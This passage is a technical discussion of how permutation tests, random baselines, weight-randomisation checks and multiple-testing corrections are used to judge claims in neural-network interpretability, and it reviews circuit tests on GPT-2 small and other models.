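In the closest analogue of the holdout permutation test, the researcher runs the network on held-out prompts and records a component's activation on each. The researcher then shuffles these activations across the prompts, runs the later layers with the shuffled values, and ranks the original loss among the losses from repeated shuffles. *DimGrow* (2025), a method for trimming the vectors inside a network, defines the same shuffle for anything from one coordinate of a vector to the output of a whole layer, and uses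 it to score importance.

The p-value is exact if the activation is independent of the label and of everything else the later layers take as input. For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, this means its output would have to be independent of the other heads' outputs. But all the heads process the same sentence, so the null hypothesis is false for almost any component whose output varies, whether or not the network uses it.

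For inputs, the remedy was a conditional shuffle, which preserves the tested input's relationship to the others. This fails inside a network because a head's output is a fixed function of the activations that enter its layer. Once we hold those activations fixed, there is nothing left to shuffle, and conditional independence holds for every component, including the ones the network relies on most.

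As with inputs, if the network ignores the component, no shuffle changes the loss and p equals 1. Any p-value below 1 therefore means that at least one shuffle changed the loss. This proves that the network responds to the component, and a p-value below 0.05 is no stronger proof of it.

The p-value is also unreliable as a test of the shuffle's average effect. Suppose that a later layer multiplies the component's activation a by another activation b, and that the product adds to the loss. Across prompts, a has a standard normal distribution, while b has the same size as a but a sign decided by a coin toss. The product averages zero both before and after the shuffle, so the shuffle has no average effect. But the product's variance is 3 before the shuffle and 1 after it, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects about 17% of the time, however many prompts the researcher uses. This is another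 form of the problem that Chung and Romano found with unequal variances.

Shuffling is still a reasonable intervention, since it amounts to ablation with a value from another input. A researcher can keep it, measure its effect on each prompt, and estimate the uncertainty from the sampling of prompts instead.

### When one changed output is enough

Since a trained network adds no randomness of its own, a researcher can compute the exact effect of an ablation on any one prompt. If ablating a component changes the output on even one prompt, the hypothesis that it has no effect on any prompt is false. There is no type I error to control, so the researcher does not need a p-value.

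Few components satisfy this hypothesis. Examples include a neuron that never activates and a head whose output weights are all zero. Confirming the hypothesis by experiment is harder than refuting it, because an untested prompt might show a change. If 300 independent prompts show no change, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of prompts would show one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

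A component's measured effect can depend on the behaviour score. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes the network's next-token probabilities from the text it generates. If the network always picks the top-scoring token, the text changes only if an intervention changes which token scores highest. A component can therefore shift every logit on every prompt without changing the text.

The average effect is a more useful target, but a null hypothesis of exactly zero is still weak, because positive and negative effects rarely cancel perfectly and more prompts are easy to obtain. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts. The average is two standard errors from zero with 2,500 prompts and twenty with 250,000, though 0.02 is tiny beside GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56. It makes more sense to decide beforehand on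 the smallest effect worth reporting, perhaps a tenth of the intact score, and test the null hypothesis that the average effect is no larger. Asiaee similarly frames certification as showing that an average over prompts and interventions exceeds a stated threshold.

Randomly swapping the intact and ablated scores within each prompt does suit this purpose. Each swap reverses the sign of that prompt's effect. Suppose ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.9, 0.4, 1.1, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 on six prompts, a total of 3.3. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, only two give a total of at least 3.3: the real one and the one that makes all six effects positive. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031.

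This test is exact if the effects are symmetric around zero. If they are not symmetric, it is still approximately valid for testing whether the average effect is zero, provided there are many prompts. To test against a threshold, the researcher first subtracts the threshold from every effect.

### Shuffling labels

Shuffling labels is the permutation test that fits most easily into existing practice. Many researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's activations. To test the probe, they can shuffle the property's labels among the texts, train a new probe, and repeat. If the labels are exchangeable, the test is exact for the null hypothesis that the activations and labels are independent. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

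The test can also account for a search over many latents. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search for SAE latents that are more active on one group of prompts than on another, scored by the largest difference in average activation over all the latents. The researchers shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the full search each time, so every shuffled search had as many chances as the real one to find a large difference by luck. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 with shuffled labels. None of the shuffles reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, just under 0.005.

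The latent with the largest difference ranked only fifteenth on the study's other ranking score. The p-value supports the claim that at least one latent distinguishes the groups, but it does not automatically apply to the latent that ranked first on another score.

Eftekharizadeh uses shuffled labels more ambitiously, as a control for an intervention. Before each multiple-choice question, the model saw a cue, a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The experiments tested whether the model's later explanation of its answer drew on its internal record of the cue.

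In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in activation space that accounted for 95% of the variation in the cue's identity (R² = 0.95). Intervening along them shifted the explanation more than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry, and the interval for the difference excluded zero for all three seeds. Many studies would have stopped at that comparison, but when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and repeated the fitting, the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size.

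Most of the apparent effect therefore did not depend on information about the cue. Fitting a direction to real activations probably moves it towards the parts of activation space that later layers are sensitive to, whatever the labels are. A random direction lacks this advantage, so it is a weaker baseline.

### Random components and random vectors

A test can also leave the data alone and compare the candidate with randomly chosen components. For example, Shi and colleagues test circuits against random subgraphs of the same network. The p-value then reflects the candidate's rank among these components, and some components rank highly in every network. For any behaviour, seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are in the top 5%, even if no head contributes much to it.

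The p-value is exact only if the candidate was drawn from the same distribution as the alternatives it is compared with, which is not true of a candidate chosen by a search. If a researcher scores 1,000 random circuits, keeps the best, and compares it with 99 new random ones on the same prompts, it will rank first about 91% of the time. On fresh prompts, a high rank accurately describes how the circuit compares with random ones, but the circuit may still be poor if the random ones are too.

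The set of components a head is ranked against matters as much as its rank. If a late head is compared with heads from the whole network, a high rank may show only that late heads have more direct influence on the output. Eftekharizadeh's control for this kind of claim uses components matched on layer, type and general importance.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) applies the same idea to patching, and repeats the search for the best heads in the control. The real experiment patches activations from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. The control instead patches a random vector into each head, ranks the heads by how much this happened to help, and then patches the best ones together. Both results therefore have the same chance to benefit from a lucky choice of heads. However, random vectors may look nothing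 like real activations, so they are easier to beat than real activations from an unrelated prompt.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) combines several of these controls. The task is to complete three-token patterns such as ABA or ABB, where A and B stand for arbitrary words. Given only the first two tokens and no examples, Gemma 2-2B follows the ABA rule 1% of the time. Wessel used a permutation test to choose 16 of the network's 208 attention heads, then replaced their activations with those from a prompt containing ten examples. This raised the rate to 56%. When random heads from outside the circuit were patched instead, the rate was below 1%.

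In a second experiment, Wessel summed the outputs of 29 significant heads into one vector for each rule. Injecting the ABA vector raised accuracy to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. Eftekharizadeh's result suggests caution about using random vectors as a control, but the patching experiment included a stronger control. The same two-token prompt produced A when the activations came from an ABA prompt and B when they came from an ABB prompt. A general disturbance would not explain why the output followed the donor prompt's rule.

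Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, also use a permutation test as a filter. They steer a model towards a concept by adding a vector to its activations, and they use the test to select layers in which tokens attend significantly to a prefix that evokes the concept. Their full method successfully steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters towards about 95% of 512 concepts, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. These steering results are the evidence that the method works, and they would stand even if the p-values used to select the layers were somewhat inaccurate.

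### Rotations and scrambled directions

A feature is often a direction in activation space, and a researcher can test whether that particular direction matters by comparing it with random ones. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports an early version of this comparison. It ablated single units by fixing their activations at zero, then tested random directions by adding noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's usual variation. A more direct null hypothesis is that the feature's vector is a random draw from all vectors of the same length.

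Removing directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing a random direction removes 1/768 of the variance on average. If the feature's direction carries 5% of the variance, removing it takes away about 38 times as much. Removing the feature may then have a larger effect than removing nearly any random direction only because the edit was larger. Drawing the random directions to match the covariance of the activations reduces this problem, though Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring the edits as well. In one model the result passed its control, but the real and control edits differed in size, so Eftekharizadeh reports that difference as an alternative explanation for the pass.

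Shuffling the coordinates of a feature's vector keeps its length and its set of values. The resulting p-value is exact if the coordinates are exchangeable, which is doubtful when some activation coordinates vary much more than others.

A researcher can also rotate all the activations at a layer, which preserves the distances and angles between them. This helps test claims about how later layers use the activations, because those layers' weights stay fixed and no longer align with the rotated vectors. It doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe that is retrained after each rotation, because training can produce weights rotated to match. The probe then reaches the same accuracy every time, so p = 1 however much information the activations contain.

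Some random references are also very easy to exceed in high-dimensional spaces. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, study whether two tasks use the same head in the same way. For each task, they find the main directions in which changes to the head's weights would affect the loss, then measure the two sets' overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. They call an overlap significant if it exceeds 95% of the overlaps between random sets with the same numbers of directions.

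For random sets, the expected overlap is the larger number of directions divided by the dimension of the space. Zhang and colleagues assign 98,304 weights to a GPT-2 small head, so two random sets of ten directions have an expected overlap of about 0.0001. An overlap of 0.001 would easily pass a significance test, even though the two tasks would have almost nothing in common. Besides testing significance, Zhang and colleagues weight the overlap by the head's importance to both tasks before they classify it.

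### The dead salmon and the weight-randomisation test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately chose a brain that could not respond to the photographs. The standard analysis of the time still found places in the brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

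*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

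These two results have different causes. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests, and its authors do not expect the weak correlations to survive one. The probe's success is real, because a random network still gives each word its own vector. The average over a sentence therefore retains some information about which words it contains, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The probe can read sentiment from the random network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent it.

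The paper's appendix turns the demonstration into a test:

1. Choose an interpretability method and a score for its result, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, arranged so that higher is better.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score T.
3. Randomise the network's weights, apply the whole method again from the start, and record the new score. Repeat this B times.
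4. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + B), where b is the number of random networks that score at least T.

Twenty random networks are just enough for a test at the 5% level. The test is exact for the null hypothesis that the trained weights are drawn from the same distribution as the random networks' weights. All the networks can be scored on the same texts, because under this hypothesis their scores are exchangeable whatever the texts are. If the researcher mistakenly analyses a random network instead of the trained one, the test will reject at most 5% of the time.

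The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, they trained probes on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the words, which random layers preserve.

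The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones at first and clearly higher towards the end of the network. The final advantage was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores, partly because those scores varied little from one network to another. It does not mean that the trained layers added a great deal of geographic information.

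What the comparison can show depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Randomising all the weights shows whether the finding requires any training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest shows whether training the later layers contributes to the finding, and randomising a single block of layers tests the contribution of training in that block. A partly trained copy of the network can show when in training the finding appears.

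Nobody believes that a trained network is a random draw, so rejecting that null hypothesis is unsurprising. Failing to reject it is often more informative, because the score may then owe little to training. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of how well small models predict brain responses to language, therefore calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". They show whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenisation and the fitted prediction. The study's main comparison is between models trained in the same way on either stories or computer code, which isolates the effect of the training text.

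### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. One version had random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another randomised the other matrices but kept the trained ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. A third was the network before training. As a control, they also ran the trained network with a random vector in place of each token, drawing a new vector each time the same token appeared.

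They used a language model to score 100 latents from each SAE. It received examples of text on which a latent was active and wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. It then used the explanation to judge whether marks in other examples picked out the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

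The SAEs may have been recovering structure that was already in the text. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of a few features from a long list, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so the result is still a sum of a few features, which an SAE can be trained to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They leave open which explanation matters more.

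In a forum thread about whether SAEs had produced their own dead salmon, one commenter blamed the result on how researchers evaluate SAEs and offered to bet that the features from random networks were much worse. Another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, and that the sample features from random networks were all of this kind. The same commenter noted that Anthropic had tried an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others.

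The results of Heap and colleagues largely support these replies. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones. They argue that a high average explainability score is poor evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained networks, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. Average explainability would have little power as the score in a weight-randomisation test, and the spread over tokens would probably have more.

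*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained network but randomises parts of the SAE. One baseline fixes the latents' directions at random values, and another fixes the weights that determine which texts activate each latent. A third lets the directions move during training but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. On Gemma 2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing latents.

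The third baseline is only partly random, because its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Two random directions in Gemma 2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so training can align a latent with a real feature far better than chance while staying within the limit. The two fully frozen baselines make a cleaner comparison, although training still changes the half of the SAE that is not frozen in each.

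## What did hypothesis tests of published circuits find?

Shi and colleagues devised five tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three strict tests check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one: it performs the task as well as the whole network does, the network cannot perform the task without it, and it has no unnecessary connections. The other two tests are more flexible and compare the circuit with random circuits from the same network.

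### The six circuits

| Circuit | Network | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Built by a compiler | Reverse a short sequence of tokens |
| Proportion | Built by a compiler | At each position, give the share of tokens that are "x" |
| Induction | Two layers, attention heads only | Continue a repeated pattern, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Complete the sentence about Mary and John |
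| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year |
| Docstring | Four layers, attention heads only | Name the next variable in the description of a Python function |

The first two circuits were built in by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a network. Because the correct circuit is known, it can serve as a check on the tests. Researchers had discovered the last four circuits in trained networks.

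Shi and colleagues define a circuit by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. To remove an edge, they replace the activation it carries, usually with its value on a corrupted prompt. For the greater-than task, the corrupted prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, which removes the information that the answer must exceed 73. For the induction circuit, they use zeros instead. Knocking out a circuit means removing all of its edges, which leaves its complement.

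### Three strict tests

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the whole network, prompt by prompt. Let Δ be the circuit's score on a prompt minus the network's. The null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε.

The experiments use ε = 0.1, so the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats the network on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and 50%. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if the true share were 60%, the upper limit under the null hypothesis.

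This test depends on how often the circuit outscores the network, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the network on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes. An exact copy of the network also fails if we apply the definition literally, because it never outscores the network. Shi and colleagues therefore counted the two built-in circuits as passing without running the test, since those circuits perform identically to the network by design.

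The independence test is a permutation test on the complement. If the circuit does all the work, the complement's score on a prompt should provide no information about the whole network's score, so the null hypothesis is that the two scores are independent. The statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. For every pair of prompts i and j, a kernel function measures how similar the complement's two scores are, Kᵢⱼ, and how similar the network's two scores are, Lᵢⱼ. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, a standard estimate is

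HSIC = (1/n²) Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers all pairs of the n prompts. It is large when prompts that look alike to the complement also look alike to the network. The researcher shuffles the network's scores among the prompts B times and recomputes HSIC. Shi and colleagues take the p-value to be the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real data. They leave out the added ones, though including them would not have changed any of their verdicts at the 5% level.

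For minimality, they measure how much each edge e contributes to the circuit C:

δ(e, C) = the average of |score of C − score of C without e| over the prompts.

To judge whether δ is large, Shi and colleagues compare it with the effects of removing edges that they assume are unnecessary. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's new edges and record the change. They repeat this to build a reference set of 10,000 edges for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 for the others. The null hypothesis for an edge is that its effect exceeds those of more than 90% of such random edges. A binomial test rejects this if the edge's effect exceeds too few of theirs, and the edge then counts as unnecessary. The test uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested, and the circuit fails if the null hypothesis is rejected for any edge.

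### What the strict tests found

| Circuit | Share of prompts on which the circuit beats the network | Equivalence | p-value for independence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Identical by design | Pass | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion | Identical by design | Pass | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | 0.669 | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | 0.01 | Fail | Pass |
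| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | 0.01 | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | 0.000 | Fail | Fail |

A pass here means that the test did not reject the null hypothesis. According to the caption of the paper's results table, a tick means that the null was rejected, but the text and the p-values clearly show that it means the null was not rejected.

It is uncertain whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The main text describes the circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and built-in circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges scored clearly above the random ones. The appendix may describe an older run. According to the notes to Blei Lab's *Circuitry*, the software for the tests, some results changed between two versions of the paper after the lab rewrote its code and changed how it counted edges.

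None of the four discovered circuits matched its network, but the gap can be small. Shi and colleagues cite a faithfulness score of 0.2 from the original study of the indirect object circuit, which is about 6% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56. A circuit can fall slightly short on most prompts and still reproduce most of the behaviour.

The induction circuit does worse than the whole network on 97% of inputs, yet what remains after knocking it out shows no detectable relationship with the network's performance. This may be because some components outside the circuit help only when the circuit is running, for example by strengthening its output, or because filling the missing edges with zeros disrupts the circuit itself.

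Shi and colleagues tested how much the failures of minimality mattered by removing edges one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about 50% of its edges, and the indirect object circuit after losing about 20%. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as more edges were removed, probably because some of its heads work against the right answer and removing them can help. A few edges of the docstring circuit were also dispensable, even though Shi and colleagues call it minimal in the main text. The random edges in that small network had effects close to zero, so a circuit edge could have a larger effect than they did while contributing almost nothing.

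### Passing by failing to reject

In an ordinary test, a researcher who hopes for a discovery has to reject a null hypothesis, and weak data make this harder. The null hypotheses of the strict tests describe a good circuit, so weak data help a researcher who wants the circuit to pass. The 5% level limits only how often a good circuit fails. How often a bad circuit passes depends on power, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge they did not study for the equivalence and independence tests.

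A poor circuit is more likely to pass the equivalence test when it is tested on fewer prompts, which gives anyone who wants a circuit to pass a reason to collect less data. For example, suppose the whole network beats a circuit on 80% of all possible prompts. With ten test prompts, the test rejects only if the circuit wins on at most one or at least nine of them, so this circuit passes 62% of the time. With 100 prompts, it passes less than 1% of the time.

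Swapping the null and alternative hypotheses fixes this problem. The null hypothesis becomes that the share of wins differs from one half by at least 0.1, and rejecting it supports equivalence. With ten prompts, even five wins would not reject it at the 5% level. With 1,000 prompts, a circuit would pass if it won between about 43% and 57% of them. All four discovered circuits would still fail, so the change matters more for future circuits.

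The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is the most exposed to this problem. Its data consist of 40 text sequences of 300 tokens each. If each sequence counts as one observation, an ordinary test of correlation would miss a true correlation of 0.3 slightly more than half the time. If each position counts separately, the sample is larger, but positions in the same text are not independent, so they can't be shuffled freely. The p-value of 0.669 is compatible with a complement that has no effect or a modest one.

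A rejection also doesn't show that the complement does much. HSIC rounded to 0.001 for the induction, indirect object and docstring circuits, although the induction circuit passed and the other two failed. The greater-than circuit had the smallest p-value of all, yet its HSIC rounded to 0.000. HSIC values from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the test results clearly don't reflect the amount of dependence. The dependence may also have little to do with the task. If both the network and the complement give higher scores to common names than to rare ones, their scores will be related even if the complement cannot tell which name is the indirect object. It would be more useful to estimate the dependence and show that it lies below a stated limit. Showing that a correlation lies between -0.1 and 0.1 would take about 270 prompts, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

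The Bonferroni correction also makes the minimality test slightly easier to pass. With 1,000 random edges and no correction, an edge counts as unnecessary if it beats fewer than about 884 of them. Correcting for a circuit of 100 edges lowers this threshold to about 867. Swapping the null and alternative hypotheses would remove the need for a correction. The null hypothesis for each edge would then be that it is unnecessary, and a circuit would pass only if the test rejected this for every edge. A circuit with an unnecessary edge could pass only if the test falsely rejected the null hypothesis for that edge, which has a probability of at most 5%.

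### Comparisons with random circuits

In the two flexible tests, rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence for the circuit. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits, measure each one's faithfulness as the average squared difference between its score and the network's, and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. Under the null hypothesis, the candidate beats each random circuit with probability at most 0.9, so a binomial test at the 5% level rejects if it beats 96 or more. The partial necessity test works the same way but compares the damage from knocking out the candidate with the damage from knocking out a random circuit.

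To draw a random circuit, Shi and colleagues take random walks through the network from input to output, collecting edges until they reach a chosen number. A researcher can make the test harder by giving the random circuits more edges than the candidate, but only up to a point, because a large random circuit may contain the whole candidate and should then do about as well. If a fraction η of the random circuits contain the candidate, Shi and colleagues suggest setting the share it must beat no higher than 1 − η.

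The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. This is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary collections of edges, but the test is easier to pass than the 90% figure suggests. If a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.9, it will contain all of 22 particular edges less than 10% of the time. Most random circuits will therefore fail at a task that needs those 22 edges, even though they have about 90% of the network's edges. The indirect object circuit passed this test but failed all three strict tests.

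Shi and colleagues make a more informative comparison with the same data. If the candidate circuit contains everything the task needs, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains the candidate. The two probabilities roughly agreed as the random circuits grew. The agreement was closer for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although the two had looked alike in the sufficiency test.

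The tests of partial necessity gave mixed results. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size drawn from the edges outside it. This test is easy to pass, because the original researchers had already left those edges out of the circuit. When the random circuits came from the whole network, the induction, indirect object and greater-than circuits still passed, but the docstring circuit did not.

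For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the entire network did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. In an invented example, the intact network has a logit difference of 3.5. Corrupting every edge makes the network behave as it would on the corrupted prompt, so the difference falls to 0. If only the circuit is corrupted, the remaining components receive a mixture of real and corrupted signals, and the difference might be −1, which is further from 3.5. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

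### What the error rate covers

The p-values in the equivalence and independence tests account for the random choice of prompts. The other three tests keep the prompts fixed, and their p-values account for the random choice of circuits or edges. A small p-value for sufficiency is therefore evidence about how the candidate circuit ranks against random circuits on the tested prompts. Sampling more random circuits doesn't make it evidence about new prompts.

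Extra random circuits can even make a claim that extends beyond the test prompts less reliable. Suppose the candidate and all the random circuits would be equally faithful over all possible prompts, and differ on the test prompts only through independent noise. With 100 random circuits, the candidate must beat at least 96 to pass, which happens with probability 5/101, about 5%. With 10,000, it must beat only about 9,050, which happens 9.5% of the time. The extra circuits measure the candidate's rank on these prompts more precisely, but that rank is due to chance.

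The rank also depends on how the researcher samples the random circuits. Random walks do not select all edges equally often, so they might rarely reach the parts of the network that matter most for a task. Matching the random circuits to the candidate by layer would address part of this problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) does this for sets of attention heads, using random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the candidate.

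Shi and colleagues also reused the data and settings of earlier studies and describe no separate set of test prompts. They tested the induction circuit, for instance, on a dataset from the study that had found it by automatic search. The p-values are therefore not protected by a split between the prompts used to find a circuit and those used to test it. This matters most for the favourable results, such as the induction circuit's two passes and the high ranks against random circuits. The failures are more convincing, because a circuit that cannot match the network on the prompts used to find it is unlikely to do better on new ones. The figures of 20% and 50% for removable edges may be slightly too high if Shi and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the order of removal and to measure faithfulness afterwards.

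Li and colleagues came closer to a real split. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of two repeated symbols and looked for heads through which the number of each symbol influenced the network's choice between "yes" and "no". They then tested the same heads on ordinary English prompts. Each prompt contained sixteen reports, such as "the item is open", and the correct answer depended on whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight chosen heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets matched by size and layer. Because no English prompt had influenced the choice of heads, luck in the selection data cannot explain the difference.

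### How later work has used the tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the work of Shi and colleagues the closest existing version of the testing it recommends, and extends the idea from circuits to probes and other kinds of explanation. Other researchers have focused on what the five tests leave out. Asiaee, for example, adds measures of uncertainty that stay valid during an adaptive search.

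All five tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined whether the search would find the same circuit again. They resampled the prompts 100 times, repeated the whole search each time, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. They also varied the wording of the prompts and the settings of the search. Small changes produced very different circuits, including for the indirect object and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. A circuit may therefore pass all five tests even though the search would have found a different circuit on a slightly different dataset.

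Some of this variation may come from surplus edges like those Shi and colleagues found. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts that differed in how common their tokens were. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

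They also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on which edges the evaluation keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, not just the edges that the search selected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points. The strict tests of Shi and colleagues keep only the selected edges, which may be one reason circuits that looked faithful in earlier work failed them.

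*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which seeks provable guarantees instead of statistical ones, ranks several meanings of minimality from weak to strong. A circuit is quasi-minimal if removing at least one particular component makes it unfaithful, and locally minimal if this is true of every component. Cardinal minimality, the strongest version, requires that no smaller circuit be faithful. The test of Shi and colleagues is closest to local minimality because it removes one edge at a time, though it compares each effect with those of random edges instead of a fixed limit on faithfulness. A locally minimal circuit can still contain surplus parts. If two edges cancel each other, removing either one alone changes the output, so both appear necessary, but removing both may change nothing.

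## How can error rates survive a search over many components?

A single test on fresh prompts keeps its error rate however long the search before it, but few studies stop at one test. A researcher may want to report several heads from the same search, monitor the results and stop once they look clear, or test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it because no other data exist. Statisticians have a remedy for each case, though some remedies need much more data than others.

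### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, each test rejects only if p is at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Each true null hypothesis has at most that probability of being rejected, so the probability of even one false positive is at most the sum, 0.05. Like the rules for combining splits, this bound holds for dependent tests, and these tests are dependent because all the heads process the same prompts. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, because a head's effect must be about 3.4 standard errors above zero in a one-sided test, instead of 1.6 for a head named in advance.

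The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts some false positives in order to find more real effects. It controls the false discovery rate, which *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines as

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of rejections and V the number of false ones. The researcher sorts the m p-values and compares the k-th smallest with kα/m. The procedure finds the largest k that meets its limit and rejects that hypothesis along with every one that has a smaller p-value. Suppose ten heads give the six p-values below and four more above 0.2.

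| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni selects two heads and Benjamini-Hochberg selects five. The third head's p-value is above its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still selects it because the fifth head's p-value meets its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. To extend the guarantee to every kind of dependence, the researcher must also divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, the factor in Hommel's rule, which is about 5.6 for 144 heads. Knockoffs can also control the false discovery rate, including for SAE latents.

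*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes the procedure as a tool for exploratory work, and it suits a shortlist that the researcher will test again. It gives less support to a claim about one particular head, because a list of 100 heads with a false discovery rate of 5% may well contain five false ones, and the most surprising head could be one of them.

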